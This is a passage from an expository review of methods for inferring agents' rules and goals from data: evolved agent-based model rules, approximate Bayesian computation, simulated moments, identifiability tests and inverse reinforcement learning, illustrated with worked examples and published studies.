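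Epstein associates the moving term with habit. Under the 2019 definition, the minus sign makes it closer to the reverse of a habit, since households that have stayed a long time become restless and frequent movers settle down. Readers may disagree about what a formula means even when it has only two terms and is easy to read.

Gunaratne and colleagues set an artificial target, a high score on an index, and did not try to match the map of any particular city, so there was no true utility function to recover. The result shows that households with these preferences could produce a mixed city, but not that real households have them. It also shows that Schelling's single factor does badly at this task.

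### Ancient farms and irrigation

The same thesis applies the method to the Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of the Pueblo households that once farmed Long House Valley in Arizona. Researchers judge the simulation by how well it reproduces the historical record of how the number of households there changed over 550 years. In the original model, a household whose farm fails moves to the closest available plot. Gunaratne let a program build alternatives to this rule from nine factors, including soil quality, distance, access to water and the presence of other households. The program could also vary which plots a household knows about.

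Gunaratne ran the search 20 times. In 15 of the runs, the best rule had an error below 733.6, the lowest that earlier researchers had achieved by adjusting the original model's numerical settings. But the runs produced different rules. In four, the final rule had households simply move to a different zone of the valley, and in two it had them choose the best soil. A rule with six factors had the lowest error, 687. Two other rules had errors of 701.2 and 701.4, but distance had opposite effects in the two.

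Gunaratne looked for factors that the successful rules had in common, rather than relying on the single best rule. The analysis used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a rule's error from the number of times each factor appeared in it. Soil quality was the most useful predictor, followed by the presence of other households. Gunaratne then wrote three short rules based on these results. In 100 runs each, with slightly different numerical settings, all three had clearly lower errors than the original rule.

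This is a sensible way to handle disagreement between runs, and the test with varied settings makes it less likely that the improvement depends on lucky tuning. The thesis goes further and concludes that the households probably did search the whole valley for good soil and company. That is a lot to infer from a single curve, especially since the fitness measure counted households and ignored where they farmed, which is what the rule is about.

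Miranda and colleagues used the same software for the automated search that outperformed the hand-written theories of the irrigation game. According to *Inverse Generative Social Science*, their primitives included similarity to the players upstream and downstream, and the search used mutation without crossover. The search found many rules that fit well, so it did not reduce the uncertainty about which rule the players actually used.

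### Recovering a rule that is already known

None of these studies can show that the method finds true rules, because that requires a test where the true rules are already known. Greig and colleagues ran two such tests in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* (2023). They generated data from two well-known simulations, deleted the agents' rule from each, and tried to evolve it again from general mathematical operations.

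The first simulation was Boids, a model of flocking. At each step, a simulated bird combines four influences: its own velocity, the velocity of its neighbours, a push away from birds that are very close, and a pull towards the centre of the wider group. It then adjusts the result so that its speed is always 5. Greig and colleagues recorded 1,400 birds for 25 steps, which gave 35,000 examples of what a bird perceived and how it flew next. The search could use 23 operations, from addition to cosines, and ran for about eight hours on a large cloud computer.

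The best program was 21 lines long and looked nothing like the original, but multiplying out the brackets removes most of the difference. Because the bird's speed is fixed, only the relative sizes of the four influences matter, so the table scales both rules to give the neighbours' velocity an influence of 1.

| Influence on the bird | Original rule | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' velocity | 1 | 1 |
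| Own velocity | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Position of very close birds | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Centre of the wider group | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Speed | 5 | 4.999 |

The search recovered the rule. Nine more runs also reached a low error, and the best rule stayed accurate on 1,000 simulations not used in training.

The other test used a model of changing opinions. Two people meet, each with an opinion between 0 and 1. If their opinions differ by less than 0.2, the opinions move closer together; otherwise they stay the same. This rule was harder to recover because it contains a condition. Three of ten repeat runs got stuck on poor solutions. Adding random noise to the data also reduced accuracy more than it did with flocking, with a sharp drop when the noise reached 0.3 on the opinion scale.

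The successful runs found rules that behave correctly but are written in strange ways. One program, which had practically no error, takes the gap *h* between the two opinions and checks whether 1/*h*² is greater than 24.9944. This is the same as checking whether the gap is smaller than 0.20002. If it is, one person moves by half the gap and the other by a quarter. These unequal moves match the original program, which presumably moved one person first and then used that person's new opinion to move the other.

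One run also shows that a rule can reproduce the observed pattern while still being wrong. At an intermediate stage, the simulated opinions formed clusters that looked the same as the original ones, but the evolved rule still moved people by the wrong amounts and had not yet captured the inequality between them. Greig and colleagues could see this only by plotting the rule's output for every possible pair of opinions. A researcher who had only the clusters would have had no reason to continue.

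Greig and colleagues gave the search each agent's inputs and outputs, so it fitted a formula to tens of thousands of individual decisions rather than trying to reproduce flocks or clusters. Studies of drinking or ancient farming, however, have only totals for a population. The tests show that genetic programming can recover a rule from detailed individual records with little or no noise, but they provide little evidence about whether it could recover one from a yearly average.

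The inputs also made the search easier. The mathematical operations were general, but the inputs included every quantity in the original rule, such as the centre of the wider group, already calculated. Only two inputs were unnecessary, the numbers of neighbours at two distances, and the best rule ignored both. In a real flock, nobody knows which of many possible cues a bird responds to.

Making the evolved programs readable was also difficult. When Greig and colleagues penalized long programs, progress stopped at once. They suspected that later mutations build on useless lines of code, so they changed the penalty to count only the lines that affect the output. The search then worked again unless the penalty was too high. A suitable penalty produced a much shorter opinion rule, nine instructions long, but did not shorten the flocking rules.

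### The choice of building blocks

A search can only choose among combinations of the primitives it is given. Vu and colleagues took all of theirs from one theory of social norms, and they acknowledge that they did not test a conventional economic consumer, who responds to prices and has a limited budget. If the price of alcohol drove part of the trend, their search could only have approximated its effect with some mixture of payoff, autonomy and norms. The permitted structure of the rules also limits what a search can find. All the searches in Epstein's collection give every agent the same formula, so they could not have found a population in which some people follow their friends and others ignore them.

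Giving the search more primitives greatly increases the number of combinations to try. One way to manage this is to replace random mutation with changes that are more likely to make sense. Greig and colleagues suggested using language models trained on program code to steer the search towards promising programs. Researchers have since built evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the new candidates, and have used them to improve statistical methods for estimating causes and effects. For agent rules, this approach would bring in ideas from far outside a single theory, but it would also make known-truth tests harder to interpret. Many papers and programs describe flocking and opinion models, so a language model might reproduce their rules from its training data instead of inferring them from the observed behaviour.

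Gunaratne's two studies of mixed neighbourhoods show how much the choice of building blocks can matter. Both started from Schelling's model and looked for rules that produce the same kind of map. In the 2019 thesis, the primitives included two measures of the neighbours' racial tolerance, and formulas could only add and subtract. Nineteen of the 20 best formulas gave households a preference for empty space around them, and Gunaratne lists this preference as one of three that together explain mixed neighbourhoods. In the 2023 study, the tolerance measures were gone and formulas could multiply and divide. The winning formula did not include isolation, and Gunaratne and colleagues report that the opposite preference, for less isolated neighbourhoods, may produce mixed patterns, though weaker ones.

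## Estimating the weights in a goal, and checking that they can be estimated

Researchers often assume the form of a goal and estimate only its weights, such as how much people care about fairness compared with income. This is a smaller problem than evolving a whole formula, but the data may still not determine the weights.

Consider a bargaining game in which one player offers another a share of $10. If the second player accepts an offer of *s* dollars, the first keeps the other 10 − *s*. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose that refusing is worth 0 to the second player and accepting is worth

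*u* = *s* − *w*(10 − 2*s*),

where 10 − 2*s* is the gap between the two incomes and *w* is the weight on fairness. A player with a weight of 0 accepts anything, while a player with a weight of 0.5 refuses offers below $2.50. A researcher knows that the offers ranged evenly from nothing to $5 and that players accepted 60 out of 100. Assuming that everyone has the same weight, what is it?

### A formula that agent-based models rarely have

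Statisticians usually estimate an unknown number from its *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the number. The bargaining game has a simple likelihood function. Players accept every offer of at least 10*w*/(1 + 2*w*) dollars, so they accept a random offer with probability *p* = 1/(1 + 2*w*). The likelihood of 60 acceptances and 40 refusals is proportional to *p*⁶⁰(1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is highest at *p* = 0.6, so the best estimate of *w* is one-third.

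The calculation is easy because each player decides independently. In an agent-based model, though, players might copy their friends or learn from earlier rounds which offers others refuse. The probability of a given number of acceptances is then a sum over every possible history with that total, and 20 players who each make a yes-or-no choice in 50 rounds have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. In *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, Carrella (2021) knows of only one agent-based model for which anyone has found a likelihood function. In the estimation guide *Agent-Based Econometrics*, Zosh, Dhameja and colleagues invite doubters to try writing even Schelling's model as a system of equations.

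### Approximate Bayesian computation

Simulation can take the place of the missing formula. *Approximate Bayesian computation* looks for weights whose simulated output resembles the data. Dignum, Choudhary and Lees (2025), in *Simulation-based inference in agent-based models using spatio-temporal summary statistics*, describe its most basic version, which has four steps:

1. Draw a weight at random from the *prior*, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data.
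2. Run the simulation with that weight.
3. Reduce the output to a few *summary statistics* and measure how far they are from the same statistics in the real data.
4. Keep the weight if the distance is small enough, and repeat.

For the bargaining game, the prior might be any weight from 0 to 1, with the number of accepted offers as the only summary statistic. Ten draws might give these results:

| Weight drawn | Offers accepted in simulation | Distance from 60 | Among the closest three? |
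|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 85 | 25 | No |
| 0.15 | 79 | 19 | No |
| 0.24 | 66 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.31 | 63 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.38 | 58 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.47 | 49 | 11 | No |
| 0.62 | 47 | 13 | No |
| 0.71 | 38 | 22 | No |
| 0.83 | 41 | 19 | No |
| 0.96 | 33 | 27 | No |

The three kept weights average 0.31, close to the exact answer of one-third. With thousands of draws, the kept weights approximate the *posterior distribution*, which describes how probable each weight is given the data, so their spread measures the remaining uncertainty. The approximation depends on how strict the cut-off is. Keeping five of these ten draws would stretch the range to 0.62, while a very strict cut-off wastes nearly every run.

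The summary statistics matter at least as much as the cut-off. Dignum and colleagues ran known-truth tests on a version of Schelling's model, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8. The final level of segregation rises with the threshold at first, but drops sharply at 0.7 and above, because such demanding households find few acceptable places and keep moving. A tolerant population and a very intolerant one can therefore produce the same final level.

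Dignum and colleagues tried adding measurements at five points in time, for five sizes of neighbourhood, or for all 25 combinations. They compared approximate Bayesian computation with two methods that train a neural network on the simulated runs to learn which thresholds go with which statistics. The neural-network methods use every run, need no cut-off, and were generally more accurate. One of them did best with all 25 statistics, but adding only the times or only the neighbourhood sizes did not always help.

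Extra statistics can make estimates worse because a simple distance counts noise as if it were information. *Calibrating Agent-Based Models with Linear Regressions* (Carrella, Bailey and Madsen, 2020) shows this with a toy model that has one unknown number between 0 and 2 and ten summary statistics, five of which are pure noise. Basic approximate Bayesian computation had a typical error of 0.129, compared with 0.058 for a regression that predicted the unknown number from the statistics and could drop the useless ones.

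### Simulated moments

Many economists prefer the *simulated method of moments*, which looks for a single best set of weights. A moment is a statistic such as an average or a variance. For each candidate set of weights, the researcher runs the model many times, because any one run may be unusual, and averages the results. If the data are a series of averages over time, such as the share of people who cooperate in each round, the score is the mean squared gap between the simulated and observed series:

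(1/*n*) × Σ (simulated average in round *t* − observed average in round *t*)².

A search algorithm then looks for the weights with the lowest score. Zosh and colleagues recommend checking how much the estimated weights depend on the particular sample. This involves drawing new data sets from the original by picking whole groups of interacting people at random, with repeats allowed, and estimating the weights again for each data set.

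### Working out rewards from journey times

The same approach works for the reward functions of inverse reinforcement learning. Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning normally need a record of every situation and action, but Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, ask what an observer can infer without one. In their example, Alice can take several routes to work and has preferences about the scenery, and the question is whether an observer can learn anything about those preferences from the length of her commute.

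An observer with a map can use the length of a trip to estimate how much a traveller dislikes certain terrain. Suppose the direct route takes 8 minutes and crosses a swamp. If Alice takes 12, she is probably avoiding the swamp, and someone who disliked it less would have arrived sooner. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested this idea on a grid. A simulated agent starts at the edge and earns a large reward for reaching the centre, but loses some for every step and for every cell with terrain it dislikes. The observer knows the map, the starting cell and the number of steps, and has to estimate how strongly the agent dislikes each type of terrain.

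For each candidate set of dislikes, the program works out the best policy, simulates journeys and compares their lengths with the observed ones. Because finding a best policy is slow, the program uses a statistical model to choose which candidates to try next. On small grids, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski could also calculate the exact likelihood by adding up the probabilities of all possible paths, if they left out journeys of more than 12 steps. Approximate Bayesian computation recovered the dislikes about as accurately as the exact method and also worked on larger grids where the exact method was far too slow.

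In one example with two types of terrain, the step counts determined the ratio between the two dislikes fairly precisely but left their overall size uncertain. This makes sense because doubling both dislikes changes few routes once they are strong compared with the effort of an extra step. A single best estimate would not have shown this uncertainty.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then used real data on how long people took to find an item in a computer menu. Their model of the user's eye movements reproduced the average times well, giving 980 milliseconds against an observed 970 when the item was in the menu and 430 against 470 when it was not. It did worse on the number of eye movements, which they had not fitted it to, giving 3.1 against an observed 2.2 when the item was present and 1.4 against 1.9 when it was absent, so it got the times about right partly for the wrong reasons. This experiment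 is also weaker evidence about goals than the grid experiment, because the researchers chose the rewards for finding the item and estimated only how long each glance and mouse movement took and how well users remembered the menu.

### Two conditions for finding the true values

An estimation method is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true values as the data and the number of simulation runs grow without limit. Carrella takes two conditions from Zhao's work that together guarantee consistency.

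The first condition is that different parameter values never produce the same output. A parameter is any adjustable number in a model, including a weight in a goal. The bargaining game fails this condition if the weight on income is also unknown. Accepting is then worth *as* − *b*(10 − 2*s*), and doubling both *a* and *b* changes no decision. Only the ratio *b*/*a* is identifiable, which is why the original formula fixed the weight on income at 1.

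The second condition is that, for given parameter values, every summary statistic settles to the same value in every sufficiently long run. In a model of a town where everyone ends up using whichever of two messaging apps happened to get ahead early, the share using the first app settles near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others, so watching one real town for longer reveals little about the residents' preferences. Economists call models that meet this condition *ergodic*. Grazzini and Richiardi (2014), in *Estimation of Ergodic Agent-Based Models by Simulated Minimum Distance*, show when methods like simulated moments are consistent for ergodic models, including while the model is still adjusting towards its long-run state.

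Carrella suspects that many agent-based models violate at least one of the conditions, and points out that checking the conditions is often impossible. Even when they hold, a guarantee about infinite data is little help to a researcher with 30 years of records and a limited computing budget.

### Forty-one models and nine algorithms

Carrella therefore measured what estimation achieves in practice. The study covers 41 simulation models, of which 21 are agent-based models from a public library and the rest are examples from earlier papers on estimation. Carrella ran each model many times with random parameter values, usually 1,250 or 5,000 times. Nine algorithms then tried to recover the parameters of some runs from their summary statistics, after learning from the other runs. The score for each parameter is

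performance = 1 − Σ|θ\* − θ̂| / Σ|θ\* − θ̄|,

where θ\* is the true value in a test run, θ̂ is the algorithm's estimate and θ̄ is the average value of the parameter, which is a sensible guess for anyone who has not seen the output. A perfect algorithm scores 1. One that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. If the true values in three runs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, always guessing 0.5 gives a total error of 0.6. Estimates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a total error of 0.2, so their performance is 0.67.

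Five of the algorithms are versions of approximate Bayesian computation. One is the basic version, two condense the statistics with a regression before comparing them, and two use a regression or a neural network to correct the weights they keep. The other four, which predict the parameters directly, are a linear regression, a generalized additive model (which adds up curves instead of straight lines) and two kinds of random forest. For each algorithm, the last column of the table gives the number of parameters on which it scored below 0.1 while another algorithm scored at least 0.3.

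| Algorithm | Times best | Median performance | Failures where another succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approximate Bayesian computation | 2 | 0.240 | 32 |
| Condensed by linear regression | 4 | 0.388 | 2 |
| Condensed by fourth-degree regression | 1 | 0.437 | 2 |
| Corrected by local regression | 16 | 0.560 | 9 |
| Corrected by neural network | 33 | 0.502 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 11 | 0.399 | 13 |
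| Generalized additive model | 69 | 0.518 | 13 |
| Quantile random forest | 14 | 0.556 | 3 |
| Regression random forest | 77 | 0.566 | 3 |

The regression random forest was most often the best algorithm, but only for about a third of the 226 parameters that at least one algorithm could estimate to some degree. The best algorithm sometimes differed even between parameters of the same model. Switching from the median algorithm to the best one raised performance by 0.23 on average, while using four times as many simulation runs raised it by only 0.04.

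An algorithm's estimates of its uncertainty can also be unreliable. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but for 85 parameters, the intervals from the neural-network version of approximate Bayesian computation did so less than 80 per cent of the time.

If all nine algorithms fail to estimate a parameter, the most likely explanation is that the model's output contains too little information about it. Ten of the 21 agent-based models had at least one parameter for which no algorithm reached a performance of 0.1. Carrella also used a higher threshold of 0.3, the best score that any algorithm achieved on a textbook example of a model that cannot be identified. With that threshold, about two-thirds of the agent-based models had at least one parameter on which every algorithm failed.

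One of the ten was the Artificial Anasazi, the simulation of ancient farmers for which Gunaratne evolved new rules. Two of its four parameters, the birth rate and the age at which women stop having children, could not be recovered because both affect population growth and population totals do not separate their effects. In a model of Ebola policy, the ability to trace cases could not be recovered because it had little effect compared with how well a serum worked and how soon patients received it. The same was true of the share of people with the best masks in a model of mask-wearing, which ranged only from 0 to 5 per cent, too little to affect the epidemic noticeably. All three parameters of an extended Schelling model could be recovered, using 77 summary statistics.

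Real applications will often do worse than this, because Carrella's tests assumed that researchers could observe everything in the summary statistics. For one model of fashions within organizations, those statistics included each employee's private threshold for joining in.

### Testing the method on invented data

Carrella advises running such a test for every new model. This takes little computation for algorithms that learn from a fixed table of runs, because every test can reuse the same table. Methods that search step by step need a new search for each test. Comparing five of these methods on 500 test cases, with 1,000 runs per search, would take 2.5 million runs instead of 1,000.

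In *Monte-Carlo Tests for Identification of Stochastic Agent-Based Models*, Zosh, Dhameja and colleagues propose four tests for search methods, for use where the true parameter values are known. The first checks whether the estimates are close to the true values. The second resamples the data to see how widely the estimates vary, and the third repeats the estimation to see whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. The fourth estimates the parameters repeatedly from the same data, so any variation must come from randomness in the model or the search.

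They applied these tests to a model of a laboratory experiment in which groups of four people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each simulated player starts with a score of *Z* for both cooperation and defection, and chooses each with probability proportional to its score. After each round, both scores shrink by a fraction *R*, and the player adds the payoff to the score of the action it took. The unknowns describe how people learn, and the game's payoffs represent what they want.

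Three search algorithms all came fairly close to the true values of *Z* = 25 and *R* = 0.1, using 150 runs per candidate. But one of them, a genetic algorithm, gave estimates of *Z* that varied across nearly the whole permitted range, even on the same data. The other two were much more precise, so the problem was in the search, not the model. A researcher who had tried only the genetic algorithm might have concluded that *Z* was unidentifiable.

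On the real data, one of the better algorithms estimated *Z* at 1.04 and *R* at 0.50. After cooperating once and earning 20 points, a player with these values cooperates again with a probability of 98 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a player with the values used in the test. The successful test is therefore weak evidence that the method is accurate for players like those in the experiment. The intervals for *R* also stop at 0.50 and those for *Z* at about 1, which suggests that the estimates reached the edge of the range searched. An obvious next step would be to widen the range and repeat the tests near the new estimates.

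### Comparing models of the agent

In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) do test their method at the values estimated from real people. They propose describing every experiment with three separate models: one of the task, one of how the agent makes decisions, and one of how the observed actions can deviate from those decisions. They can write down a likelihood because they record each choice individually and their tasks are simple.

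In one experiment, 60 people repeatedly chose between two buttons. One button paid out with a fixed but unknown probability, and the other with 1 minus that probability. Ostwald and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first chooses at random. The second estimates the probability that the right-hand button pays, and after each trial moves the estimate a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the latest evidence. The third, a Bayesian learner, makes the best possible use of the evidence, which amounts to moving the estimate by a fraction that shrinks from one-third to one-quarter to one-fifth and so on.

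They first simulated each kind of agent and checked whether their model comparison, which penalizes extra parameters, identified the right kind. It was reliable unless about 40 per cent or more of the actions were slips. Recovering λ was harder. Estimates were good for true values between 0.1 and 0.3, but above 0.5 they hardly changed with the true value.

More data would not fix this. When λ is above one-half, a single outcome always moves the agent's estimate past the midpoint, so the agent picks whichever button the last outcome favoured. Agents with λ of 0.6 and 0.9 therefore make identical decisions. Some participants had estimated λ values as high as 0.67, which can show only that their λ is above one-half.

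The Bayesian learner was the best model for 44 of the 60 participants, and the fixed-fraction learner was best for the other 16. Ostwald and colleagues then simulated each participant with the best model and the estimated values. The simulated players chose the better button more often than the real ones in the first few trials, and less often after the tenth. About five participants favoured the worse button early on, which none of the models explains. Although the Bayesian learner was the best model for most participants, it did not accurately describe how these people learned.

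### When the assumed form is wrong

If a method fails a known-truth test, it cannot recover a weight even when the model is exactly right, so there is no reason to trust its estimate of that weight from real data. Passing shows that the method can find the weights from this kind and amount of data, at least near the values tested, if people really have a goal of the assumed form, but it is no evidence that they have such a goal. Carrella therefore treats these tests as a part of estimation that comes before any check of the model against reality, and Zosh and colleagues stress that only those who believe the model need accept the estimates.

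In the bargaining game, suppose the players do not care about the gap between incomes but are too proud to accept less than $2. They accept 60 per cent of offers between nothing and $5, exactly as players with a fairness weight of one-third would. The researcher's method still passes every known-truth test, because it accurately recovers fairness weights from simulated players who have them. With a million offers, it would estimate *w* as 0.33 with a tiny margin of error, although the players give the income gap no weight.

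The mistake would show if the players divided $20 instead, with offers spread evenly from $0 to $10. Players with a fairness weight of one-third would then refuse anything below $4 and accept 60 per cent of offers, as before. The proud players would still accept anything from $2 upwards, which is 80 per cent of offers.

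## Inferring rewards from individual agents' actions

The observer who knew only the length of Alice's commute had to consider every route that takes that long. A record of her route would show what she chose at each junction and what she passed up. Inverse reinforcement learning normally works from records like this.

Such records also make it much easier to write down a likelihood function. Because the data include each agent's situation, a researcher can calculate the probability of each recorded choice under a proposed goal and multiply these probabilities together, without simulating the whole society.

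The researcher has to specify what agents can perceive, what they can do and how each action changes their situation. In other words, the whole Markov decision process must be known except for the reward function.

### Rewards as weighted features

A model with thousands of situations would need thousands of separate rewards. Most methods therefore describe each situation *s* by a shorter list of measurable features, φ(*s*), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

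*R*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + …

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example. One feature might be whether the car has just hit another, and a second might be whether it is in the middle lane. The weights *w* represent how much the driver cares about each feature.

With this kind of reward, the value of a policy π depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates. Abbeel and Ng call these amounts the policy's *feature expectations*:

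μ(π) = E[φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …].

E is an average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected total reward is *w* · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good for any weights.

Suppose a man can cycle to work by two routes. The direct one takes 10 minutes and crosses three busy junctions, while the one through the park takes 13 minutes and crosses none. He goes through the park on 80 days out of 100. If we ignore γ, his feature expectations are 12.4 minutes and 0.6 junctions per trip.

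### Choices that are only roughly rational

If the man always took the better route and his weights never changed, he would go the same way every day unless the two routes were exactly equal. Real behaviour is less regular, so many methods assume that agents are *noisily rational*. They usually choose good actions, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

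*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over all available actions. With two options of equal value, the agent picks each half the time. If one option is better by 1 unit, the agent picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3 units, the agent picks it 95 per cent of the time.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists arrived at the same formula independently. In the economists' version, people make no mistakes but respond to things the observer cannot see. For example, the cyclist might take the direct route only when there is a headwind in the park.

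A modeller also has to decide whether to apply the formula to each decision or to a whole sequence of decisions. Suppose a road forks, and one branch leads straight to the destination while the other later splits into two, giving three equally good routes. If the formula applies at each fork, and each branch is worth as much as the best route beyond it, the direct route has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the formula to whole routes, which gives each a probability of one-third. A modeller can therefore infer different weights from the same trips, depending on the version used.

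### Adjusting the weights until the behaviour matches

The method that Ziebart and colleagues developed finds the weights by trial and correction:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work out how a noisily rational agent with those weights would behave.
3. Calculate the feature expectations of that behaviour.
4. Compare them with the observed ones. If the real agent accumulates more of a feature than the simulated one, raise its weight. If it accumulates less, lower the weight.
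5. Repeat until the differences are negligible.

When the environment has no random events, each correction moves the weights in the direction that increases the likelihood of the data fastest, and the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one.

Suppose we know that the cyclist's penalty for each minute is 0.5 units and want to find his penalty for each junction. In each round of the table, we change our estimate of the junction penalty by 0.3 times the gap between the simulated number of junctions and the observed 0.6.

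| Round | Cost of a junction | Chance of taking the direct route | Simulated junctions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82% | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 46% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 30% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 25% | 0.74 |
| Final | 0.96 | 20% | 0.60 |

The 20 days on the direct route make such a precise estimate possible. If he had gone through the park every day, the program would have kept raising its estimate of the penalty for a junction without ever settling, and an observer who assumed perfect rationality could have concluded only that the penalty is at least 0.5. The precision also depends on the assumed formula for noise, and a different formula would give a different penalty for the same 20 days.

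We also had to fix the weight on each minute in advance, because choices between two routes cannot determine two weights. Larger problems need similar restrictions because different reward functions can produce identical choice probabilities, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips. Given the start and destination of 7,403 other trips, the model predicted routes that shared 79 per cent of their distance with the real ones on average. The average was 72 per cent for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The learned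 weights helped, but most of the match came from the drivers' preference for fast routes.

Later applications are much larger. Rawat and Rust describe one for Google Maps that estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. A reward function of that size is useful for recommending routes but too large for anyone to interpret as an account of what travellers want. Traffic researchers also use learned rewards to control simulated drivers, although *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that training many drivers at once is hard because each driver's learning changes the conditions for the rest.

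### Imitating an agent without finding its reward

Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm matches feature expectations in another way. It starts a list with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the observed agent does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats both steps, comparing the agent with every policy on the list, until no weights give the agent a noticeable advantage over all of them. The algorithm returns the whole list, and a suitable mixture of its policies closely matches the observed feature expectations.

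For the cyclist, the algorithm might start with a policy of always taking the direct route, which takes 10 minutes and has three junctions. His averages are 12.4 minutes and 0.6 junctions. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions uses the differences as its first weights, +2.4 for each minute and −2.4 for each junction. The park route is best under these weights. A mixture of 20 per cent direct and 80 per cent park matches his averages exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has imitated him perfectly, but with a reward function in which he enjoys every extra minute of the journey.

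Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward, but they guarantee good performance if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. In that case, a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the observed agent earns nearly the same total reward, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee is enough for teaching a machine to drive, but not for inferring the driver's goals.

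### Rebuilding a segregated society

Lee, Rucker and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Construction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this algorithm to build an agent-based model directly from data. They first wrote a simulation of 700 people moving around and talking in a public space. Each person has one of two values of a fixed trait, such as religion, and behaves in one of three ways:

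- *Unbiased* agents talk to anyone for a random time of 1 to 10 ticks (the simulation's units of time), then move a short or a long distance at random.
- *Weakly biased* agents talk to people like themselves for five ticks and then move a short distance. They talk to others for two ticks and then move a long distance.
- *Strongly biased* agents talk to people like themselves for ten ticks and to others for one, and always move a short distance afterwards.

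Lee and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the simulation from its output in six steps.

1. They recorded the agents' situations and actions, in 20 sets of 50 consecutive actions.
2. They defined the decision process. An agent's situation consists of the length of its current conversation, whether its latest partner shared its trait, whether anyone is near enough to talk to, and whether its surroundings are familiar. There are 29 possible situations and four actions: start talking, continue talking, move a short distance and move a long distance. Every situation counts as a separate feature with its own weight.
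3. They calculated each agent's feature expectations and grouped agents with similar ones. The clearest division was into three clusters, the same as the number of types they had written.
4. For each cluster, they estimated from the data how each action changes an agent's situation. Where the data had gaps, they copied probabilities from similar cases or used averages across the clusters.
5. They ran the algorithm on each cluster to obtain reward functions and the behavioural rules that maximize them.
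6. They put agents with these rules into a new simulation.

They compared the two simulations on two measures. Spatial segregation is the average percentage of people within a small radius who belong to the local majority. Social segregation is the percentage of conversation time that people spend with others like themselves.

| Ticks | Spatial, original | Spatial, rebuilt | Social, original | Social, rebuilt |
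|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 72.90 | 73.61 | 81.50 | 82.04 |
| 301–600 | 75.39 | 76.01 | 84.97 | 85.64 |
| 601–900 | 77.83 | 76.18 | 85.86 | 86.12 |
| 901–1,200 | 75.76 | 78.09 | 86.20 | 86.33 |

The rebuilt society stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on both measures. For individual agents of the two biased types, the learned rules also gave the correct action in every situation that occurred in the data.

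For each cluster, the algorithm returned a set of reward functions rather than just one. Each had its own behavioural rules, and the algorithm also gave the proportions in which to mix those rules. These proportions describe how to imitate the cluster, not how likely each reward function is to be the true one. For the biased agents, Lee and colleagues kept only the rules with the largest share. The unbiased agents behave randomly, which no single set of fixed rules can reproduce, so Lee and colleagues gave different rules to different agents in the right proportions. Each unbiased agent in the original society varies the length of its conversations, but those in the rebuilt society have fixed habits that differ only from agent to agent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method of Ziebart and colleagues is a better choice for random behaviour, since it produces a single random policy.

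More fundamentally, the original agents had no reward function. A strongly biased agent walks away from an agent unlike itself after one tick because its program contains that instruction, not because it expects to benefit. The experiment can therefore test whether the method recovers the agents' rules, which it largely does, but not whether it recovers their rewards. It shows that a reward function can summarise the behaviour of agents that pursue no goal, so a similar success with real people would be no evidence that they were maximising the reward the algorithm found.

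Lee and colleagues argue that a reward is more useful than a list of observed actions because it also predicts behaviour in situations missing from the data. For example, the biased agents never have long conversations with others unlike themselves. Under the learned rules, an agent in such a conversation would end it and move away, over a long distance if weakly biased and a short one if strongly biased. This prediction is sensible, but it depends partly on probabilities that the researchers filled in by hand in step 4. They also did not compare their model with one that copies the most common action in each situation, so it is unclear how much the rewards contributed to the match.

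### A flock with real costs

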